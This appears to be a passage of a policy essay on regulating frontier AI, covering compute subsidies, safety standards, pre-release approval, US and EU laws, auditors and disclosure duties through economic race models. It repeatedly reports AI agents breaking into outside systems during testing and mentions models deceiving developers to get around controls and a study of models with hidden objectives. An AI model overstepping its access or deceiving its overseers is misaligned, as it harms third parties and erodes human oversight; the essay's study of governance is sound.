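A government could also subsidise computing power and hope that developers would use some of it for safety, but the result depends on how they use the rest. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are alike, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only if extra resources improve performance faster than they improve safety. Otherwise, a tax on computing power would increase the danger and a subsidy would reduce it.

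If competitors differ, the effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing a developer much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually makes everyone safer. Subsidizing one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes everyone less safe, plausibly because the race becomes closer without the winner becoming much more careful. A government would therefore have to judge which developer was the most careful and by how much.

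Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the number of developers also matters. In their model, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make a catastrophe less likely when there are few developers, but more likely when there are more than a critical number, at which AGI becomes a net loss even for the winner. One plausible explanation is that developers with few rivals use some of the extra resources to prevent a catastrophe because AGI is still worth winning, while those in a crowded race put more of them into speed. A tax on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with few developers, as could a subsidy in a crowded one.

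Nobody knows which side of that level the real industry is on, because that depends on the value of AGI and the harm a catastrophe would cause. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors, then giving the remaining ones enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. She and her co-authors also see merit in a publicly funded AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, since private developers might respond by becoming more cautious. With such a project, the government could decide directly how much of its money went into safety, which it cannot easily do when it gives a private developer cheaper chips.

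## Safety standards, testing and approval before release

A tax can slow a race only if it outweighs what developers gain by taking each other's customers, and officials can only guess at that gain. A minimum standard that binds every developer doesn't require that guess, because no developer loses customers to rivals by taking a precaution that the rivals must take too.

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost each of two developers $40 million and save it $100 million in expected damage to its own business. If both tested, each would be $60 million better off than if neither did. But if only one tested, it would also lose $150 million of business to the other, leaving it $90 million worse off and its rival $150 million better off. As a result, neither tests. A law that requires both to test gives each the $60 million, and its drafters don't need to know how much business a developer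 would lose by testing alone.

If the tests mainly protect outsiders, developers will have less reason to support the standard. If testing saved each developer's own business only $10 million, each would lose $30 million by testing, even if its rival tested too. The standard would still stop rivals from undercutting a careful developer, but both developers would have a reason to evade it, so it would need inspectors and penalties.

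In Gan's model of three racing developers, a limit on research reduces the risk of catastrophe far more if it binds all three. If one developer alone cut its research to that limit, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. Gan calculates that the chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the limit bound all three.

### What a standard should specify

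A standard can specify a required outcome, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI agent breaks into an outside system during a run. Developers can then meet the limit in the cheapest way they find. Proving that they have met it is difficult. A tester who sees no failure in n representative runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing that a system meets a one-in-a-million limit requires about three million runs without a failure. Anthropic's three break-ins occurred in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If they were spread randomly across the runs, an evaluator who watched 10,000 of those runs would have had an 81% chance of seeing none.

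A standard can instead prescribe procedures, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet or devoting a fixed share of computing power to safety research. Inspectors can check procedures more easily, but a list of them soon goes out of date. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that with a rigid list, requirements that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can also appear to follow a procedure without actually doing so. A rule to keep test machines offline might not have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, because the company believed its machines were offline.

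The remaining option is an evidence standard, under which the developer argues, with supporting test results, that its model is safe enough, and an outsider judges the argument. OpenAI introduced an internal version of this in November 2026. An evidence standard can keep up with new methods, and it puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the model. But the developer chooses which evidence to present, and the standard's value depends on how good the judge is. A sensible law would probably prescribe procedures where experts already know what works, as in computer security, and demand evidence for everything else.

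### Approval on the model of aviation

Until 2026, Amodei mostly supported transparency laws because he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. In June that year, he argued that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had changed this. He proposed that the government regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with tests before release and the power to block models that fail.

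The law would first have to define which models it covers. Amodei would include every model above a threshold of computing power. Officials can check that figure, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The law could also cover any model that shows dangerous abilities in a quick test, or every new model from a developer that spends more than a certain amount.

A qualified outside body would test each covered model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for the risk that people lose control of it, and for its ability to automate AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

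Next, the government would decide whether the results show an unacceptable risk. Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that testers flag 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, they would flag on average 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones. If the government blocked every flagged model, about two thirds of the blocked models would be safe. If blocking a safe model costs society $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one does $50 billion of harm, this policy would prevent $225 billion of harm at a cost of $9.5 billion. If releasing a dangerous model does only $1 billion of harm, the policy would prevent $4.5 billion of harm at the same cost.

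Approval before release therefore makes sense for preventing catastrophes but not ordinary defects, which supports Amodei's decision to limit it to a few severe dangers. A narrow power is also harder to abuse. An official who could block any model for any reason could punish a company that had fallen out of favour, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

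The government could also reverse a release. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Officials would have to decide whether to allow that kind of release before the developer publishes the model.

The same case shows where the aviation model can fail. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes was approved. Aviation regulators have a century of crashes to learn from and certify aircraft that change slowly, whereas AI developers replace their best models every few months.

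Another weakness is that the approval power Amodei proposes applies to release, while the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. His proposed security standards, regular attack exercises and prompt incident reports would address part of this gap. To close it, the law would also have to require a review before a developer's staff or test systems could use a powerful model.

### When no developer can pass

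If nobody can show that the next generation of models is safe enough, an approval law becomes a pause on releases, as its opponents argue. But unlike a pause with a fixed end date, a developer can end this one by producing better evidence. The first to do so would be the only one selling next-generation models until its rivals caught up. Developers would therefore have a reason to invest in safety research, but also to hide bad results and pressure the evaluators.

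A ban on release would still let developers train stronger models and use them in their own research, which would expose the public to much of the danger without the benefits. If the law also required approval for training, a test that nobody could pass would amount to a full pause.

Even people who favour approval expect it to work partly through delay. In the scenario behind Gan's figures, the AI Futures Project guessed that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each developer's risk and the government capped it. Gan models this regime as a 12-month halt to capability research at the start of the takeoff, while safety research continues.

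A government might struggle to keep every leading model off the market for a year, because developers with computing bills, their investors and customers, and officials worried about China would all press the regulator to relax its standard. A limited release to vetted users would relieve some of the pressure, and Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage rule offers one way to manage such a release. The regulator could instead approve each new model if it adds only a little risk to that of the models already on sale. This relative standard is easier to meet, but ten releases that each add one percentage point of risk add about ten points in total.

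The main choice for legislators is therefore who should bear the burden when there is too little evidence to tell whether a model is safe. An approval law keeps such a model off the market, while a law that lets officials intervene only after they have found a serious danger allows its release.

### What compulsory safety effort achieves

A weaker rule would leave releases alone and require every developer to spend more on safety. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing power that all three racing developers must devote to safety research:

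| Compulsory safety share | Research share that developers choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a common rule also sets their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 21 percentage points, partly because developers speed up in response. With better safety research, a month of delay removes less hazard, so developers have less reason to wait. The takeoff shortens from 18 months to about 16, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates.

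The faster race explains only part of the disappointing result. Gan's equations imply that if developers had kept their research at 50% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46%, so the extra speed cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. The rest of the shortfall comes from the model's assumption that half of what developers learn about safety needs no computing power of its own, while the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Giving safety research five times the computing power therefore produces only 1.6 times as much learning. Nobody has measured this relationship, and the rule would lower the risk further if safety research makes better use of computing power than Gan assumes.

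The model probably also overstates the speeding up. With 25% of computing power going to safety and 75% to capability research, none is left to serve customers. Developers in the model accept this because they care only about what their business is worth at the end of the takeoff, but a real developer needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips. A realistic figure under Gan's other assumptions would lie between 46% and 54%.

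That is still far above the 4.1% in the bottom row. A standard for safety effort stops developers from undercutting one another on safety, but they still compete on speed. Adding a simple cap that held research at 50% would achieve the 46%, about as much as Gan's model gives for a 12-month delay without extra safety effort.

### The White House accord

The United States has so far relied on promises. An executive order in June 2026 set up federal reviews of the most advanced models, but Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) described them as voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls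 that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

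The board committee could matter more than it seems. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore a board committee that heard such warnings directly. But directors normally look after the company's interests, so they have more reason to prevent harm that would cost the company money than harm to outsiders.

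The accord imposes no penalties, so as a minimum standard it does not free developers from the fear of being undercut. A company that cuts an audit short to release first risks little more than embarrassment. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start", as Basu reported. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law one day.

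The accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore concludes that it will not slow the race, and that its audits can reduce the danger only by increasing safety effort, within the limits shown in the table above. This conclusion follows from how the model represents developers, with audits that cannot find anything. A real auditor might discover a fault that delays a release by months. But the accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so outsiders may never learn whether this has happened.

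### Binding rules in Europe and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require approval before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

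A 3% fine on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. In Gan's scenario, moving a month faster is worth roughly $40 billion to a developer of Anthropic's size. The $40 billion figure is only illustrative, but the gap is wide enough that the power to keep a model out of Europe probably deters developers more than the fine does.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed break-ins during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act does not cover the best-documented harm that frontier developers did to outsiders in 2026.

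The US states of California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, also requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), published shortly before the governor signed the bill in July. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the annual audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The delay gives auditors time to prepare, but if the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, the first audits will examine systems that can handle tasks about nine times as long as today's.

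### The bills in Congress

Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating the bill that comes closest to Amodei's proposal. Rozen (2026) first reported the terms in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

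A duty to take reasonable steps has the same gap as negligence law, because a model can remain very dangerous after its developer has taken those steps. The power to block releases would fill that gap. But the senators had published no bill text, and Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

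In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined rules for frontier models with measures on AI literacy, cybersecurity and the workforce. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws.

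Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, a speed that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* considered fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would place heavier duties on larger developers, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it.
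- Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed private verifier, with access to their records at any time, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.
- If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the longer order only on a fresh finding.

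The bill's greatest strength is that it covers development and internal use, where the 2026 break-ins happened. Unlike Amodei's proposal, it does not require approval before release, so a model goes on sale unless someone finds an imminent danger. The secretary would have to justify the order in a hearing. That protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but it also allows the release of a model with dangers nobody yet understands.

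The verifiers would apply a weak test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has done enough if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion of benefits and $20 billion of expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if another $1 billion of testing could halve the harm. Legislators could correct this by having verifiers also check whether any further precaution would prevent more harm than it cost.

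The bill also covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so as algorithms improve, the law would not cover a growing number of dangerous models.

Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime, which executives would probably take more seriously than the fine.

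The FRONTIER Act would permanently bar states from imposing their own requirements for frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, a provision aimed at laws such as SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this provision and the Act's lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

| Measure | Outside check | Power over a model | Status in December 2026 |
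|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation by the Commission | Commission can restrict it in the EU | In force; investigations planned |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | No approval before release | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Auditor that the company hires | None | Signed; voluntary |
| Senate draft | Undecided | Government could block its release | No published text |
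| FRONTIER Act | Annual audit and licensed verifier | Temporary emergency orders | Not passed |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it has been since July. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new, Democratic-led Congress. On 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced another plan, backed by members of both parties.

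### Private certifiers and the race to the laxest

The FRONTIER Act, with its licensed verifiers, is one of several proposals to have private bodies do much of a regulator's work. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which the government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that met them. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with their models. Virginia has ordered its officials to study private verification, DLA Piper reports, but does not yet require it.

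Private testing bodies can pay salaries that a government agency cannot, which helps them hire experts. They can also change their tests without waiting for a legislature. Several of them could try different methods, so that regulators learn which work best.

But developers would choose and pay their certifiers, and a certifier can win customers by being lenient. Suppose a developer pays its certifier $15 million a year, and the certifier's licence is worth $200 million in future profit. If the certifier insists on a costly delay, the developer moves to a rival and the certifier loses the $15 million. Giving way raises its chance of losing its licence by two percentage points a year, an expected cost of $4 million, so it gives way. Being strict would be more profitable only if leniency raised that chance by more than 7.5 points. Credit-rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008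 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities, and many with top ratings later failed.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. The threat of losing a licence would work less well for rare disasters. If lax verification causes a 1% chance of disaster each year, a lax verifier has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one.

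In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled a market that pays certifiers for each fault they find. They found that these bounties can fail because developers learn to behave just well enough to pass the tests that certifiers already run, which leaves certifiers little reason to invent better ones. The paper recommends paying certifiers by default and withholding the money when they miss a danger they should have caught. That requires the government to check some of their work.

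Protection from lawsuits would also leave a certified developer with no financial reason to spend $3 million to prevent another $5 million of harm from misuse. Supporters can reply that victims would lose little, since courts might award them almost nothing under negligence law anyway. But in that case developers would gain little from protection and have no reason to volunteer for certification. Certification would attract developers only where liability is strong, which is also where victims would lose the most. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dilemma by requiring verification for the largest developers instead of offering them protection in return.

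### Independent and competent auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that audits are more accurate when the audited company doesn't pay the auditor. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that a factory met the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on randomly chosen factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

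None of the American measures goes that far. The FRONTIER Act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and a federal watchdog would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But each developer would hire its own verifier, and because only a handful of companies would need one, a single client could provide much of a verifier's income. Congress could adopt the Gujarat system by charging developers a levy and letting officials assign the verifiers.

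Dangerous AI capabilities are harder to measure than smoke from a factory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation and concluded that the blueprint's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Most of the people best placed to develop these methods work for AI developers or used to work for them. A strict rule on independence would exclude many of these people, while a loose one would let staff move back and forth between a developer and the body that evaluates it. Government testers would be independent of the developers but would still be subject to political pressure.

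Regulators could test how competent auditors are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. Officials could set a similar test for every organisation that applies for an auditing licence, and repeat it as models become more capable.

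## Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty requires a developer to report what it knows about its models but doesn't restrict how it builds or releases them. The duty's effect on external costs depends on who receives the information and whether they have any reason to protect the people who bear those costs.

### Who acts on what developers disclose

Customers pay for safety only where it affects them, as in Tsoy's model. A travel agency that reads about an AI agent breaking into another company may still worry about its own data and choose a different developer.

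Insurers have a better reason to act, because liability insurance pays for harm to strangers. Incident reports would give them some of the loss records they lack, and a developer with a bad record would pay a higher premium. This works only if the developer needs insurance and the policy covers AI, and many insurers are now excluding it.

Courts can hold a developer to its own promises. If it publishes a plan to test its models for hacking ability and then skips the tests, a company harmed by one of them has good evidence of carelessness. But the company must first learn that a model caused its loss, and the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

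In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that Anthropic had backed disclosure laws partly because the evidence they produced could later help legislators target the most worrying risks. Third parties, for whom regulators are supposed to act, gain little from this evidence until the resulting rules are in place.

Staff often learn of a danger before anyone else, and they can object, resign or tell the authorities. Many also own shares that could lose value if a release were delayed.

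Evidence from other industries suggests that disclosure can change conduct even when customers are not the victims. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, studied American mining companies that had to include their safety records in reports to investors. Injuries fell by about 13%, although the records were already on a government website. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, found that water quality improved after American states made fracking companies disclose details of their wells, and they attributed the improvement to public pressure. Such pressure may work less well for AI, because people who live near a well know where it is and whom to blame, whereas a company doesn't know in advance that an AI agent will break into its systems.

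### The laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties.

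New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The two laws are similar:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
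| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers catastrophic harm, and theft or loss of control of a model if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so unless they met that last test, SB 53 did not require the developers to report them.

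A shorter reporting deadline helps only after a developer has noticed the incident. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in. A 72-hour limit would then have brought the report forward by 12 days at most. A duty to search test records regularly would have helped more.

SB 53 also keeps incident reports out of the public record and does not require a developer to tell the victim. The state's annual summary will not identify the companies involved. A hacked company could therefore be unaware of a break-in that both the developer and the state knew about. Every American state already requires companies to notify people when hackers take certain personal data. A similar duty to notify those harmed by AI agents would let them repair their systems and claim compensation.

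The computing threshold leaves a larger gap because, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. The laws still cover Anthropic if it has trained any model above the threshold, but the main duties apply only to such models. A developer doesn't have to publish a report before releasing a record-setting model below the threshold, or report incidents involving it afterwards. Kaplan's figures don't show how many rival models the laws also miss. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. One remedy would be to apply the duties to the most capable models of every developer above the revenue threshold, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them.

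### What the fines have to outweigh

California's attorney general enforces the penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. That revenue was growing by about 13% a month, so if new models drove all the growth, a developer that fell a month behind would lose roughly $650 million of revenue in the first month alone. In Gan's illustrative scenario, moving a month faster is worth about $40 billion to a developer of Anthropic's size. Nobody has directly measured the value of a month's lead, but a $1 million fine is tiny compared with either estimate.

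The fine doesn't need to be very large, because neither law makes a developer wait. An honest report costs little to write, so a $1 million fine may be enough to make a developer with nothing to hide write one. It may not be enough when reporting honestly would be expensive.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in claims and repairs, and a concealed incident has a 30% chance of coming out. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost of concealment is 30% of $21 million, or $6.3 million, so the developer keeps quiet. The fine would have to reach about $47 million to make reporting cheaper than concealment. A $1 million fine would be enough if the chance of exposure were just over 95%.

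Whistleblower protection raises that chance. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger that breaks no law has less protection. Extending the protection to all staff and contractors would probably do more for honest reporting than a modest increase in the fine.

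### When rivals know each other's strength

Rivals also read disclosures. This can protect third parties, as when OpenAI's report led Anthropic to find its own break-ins. But a developer that learns about a rival's capability can also judge when cutting corners might win the race.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: teams know nobody's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. As before, e is the enmity between teams and µ reflects how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

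| e | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but no law can stop developers from knowing how good their own models are, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, so close races are the dangerous ones. When capabilities are private, the danger is that a weak team wins, which happens only if its rival is weak too. As skill counts for more, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so secrecy becomes safer. When skill and enmity both count for little, openness can be safer.

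In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A lead of d multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(m·d), where m measures how decisive small leads are. In one of the paper's examples, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, on a scale where dropping all precautions gains one point. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less from cutting corners, and public information becomes safer than private information.

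The paper gives examples from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Public evidence that the race was close made it more hurried. With long-range missiles, the harm came from uncertainty. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning them out "like sausages", and American officials feared they were far behind. By the time they learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four, the United States had built 40. An unverified boast can therefore be worse than saying nothing or providing proof. But Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one case for each combination of secrecy and closeness, so their examples illustrate the theory but do not test it.

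Nobody knows m for AI. Published test scores already show that the leading developers are close, so a law requiring them to publish more scores might change little. News about unreleased models could matter much more.

### Seeing a rival speed up or stop

In the models above, teams use information only to decide how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers also need it to sustain the threat that keeps them pacing, because a developer can respond only once it sees its rival break away.

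In one version of their model, a developer can hide its progress for a fixed period, until it releases a system. A developer that breaks away builds up a lead during this delay and keeps much of the benefit even if its rival then races too. Whether this ruins pacing depends on the hazard. In the earlier example, pacing is impossible at a hazard below 0.1 a year, and at a hazard above 0.3 it survives any delay. Between those levels, the longest delay that pacing can survive is given by the model's formula. It is almost three years at a hazard of 0.2, but only six months at 0.12.

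Secrecy about internal models therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, within each developer could shorten the delay. They probably understate the case for this, because they assume that a hidden model does no harm before release, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

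*Racing to Ruin* concerns a different fact, whether a rival has stopped for good. If each developer is sure that the other is rational, even a long delay in learning of a stop can be harmless. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a race with a high, constant hazard, the race can go on forever only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

With little trust, faster news can at first make restraint harder. Suppose that each developer sees only an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational and would stop in response. If both plan to stop today, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. The outcome depends on the average delay before that proof arrives:

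- **More than about 28 months.** Waiting for proof is too dangerous, so both developers may stop at once. An endless race is also possible.
- **Between about 7 and 28 months.** Waiting for proof is attractive enough that neither developer stops, so the proof never comes. The race always continues until disaster strikes.
- **Less than about 7 months.** A developer gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. The risk of an endless race between two rational developers falls as news gets faster, although even instant news guarantees only that it is no higher than about 30%.

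In this example, faster news has that perverse effect only if each developer thinks there is a roughly 7% to 12% chance that its rival is rational. At higher levels of trust, faster news helps or does no harm. The result is a reason to avoid half-measures between developers that deeply distrust each other, but a weak argument for secrecy in general.

### Safety warnings that give away progress

A developer that reports a dangerous ability helps others defend themselves but also reveals that it has built a model with that ability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that has firm evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. A rival that reads the warning learns that rushing is riskier than it thought, but also that it may have fallen behind. In the model, advanced developers lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

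In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced developers with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and 61% of the warnings make the rival speed up. A larger reward for publishing raises the publication rates to 33% and 50%, but every warning then makes the rival speed up. Warnings then raise the chance of an accident by 0.08 percentage points instead of lowering it by 0.02.

Letting developers also report a weakness confidentially to the people who can repair it works much better than relying on public warnings. Ding assumes that a confidential report gives only two thirds of the protection of a public warning. Even so, when developers can choose between the two, only 8% of public warnings make the rival speed up, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

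With the same invented figures, a rule requiring developers to publish every dangerous finding would always lead the rival to speed up, and would raise the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. A rule requiring them to report every finding confidentially would lower it by 0.4 points. The first result assumes that a faster rival adds more danger than the repairs prompted by a public warning remove. If the repairs removed more, compulsory publication would also make people safer.

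There is some evidence that rivals respond to hints of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on a mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, though these were rumours of success, not a safety warning. After Anthropic announced the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI expanded its programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools, but Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

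Ding's model supports California's decision to keep incident reports confidential, and notifying victims privately would be consistent with this. In the model, if a developer's only reward for publishing a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall. This reduction is no longer guaranteed if a warning protects the developer's own customers but endangers strangers by speeding up the race, which is one reason not to let developers decide entirely for themselves what to report.

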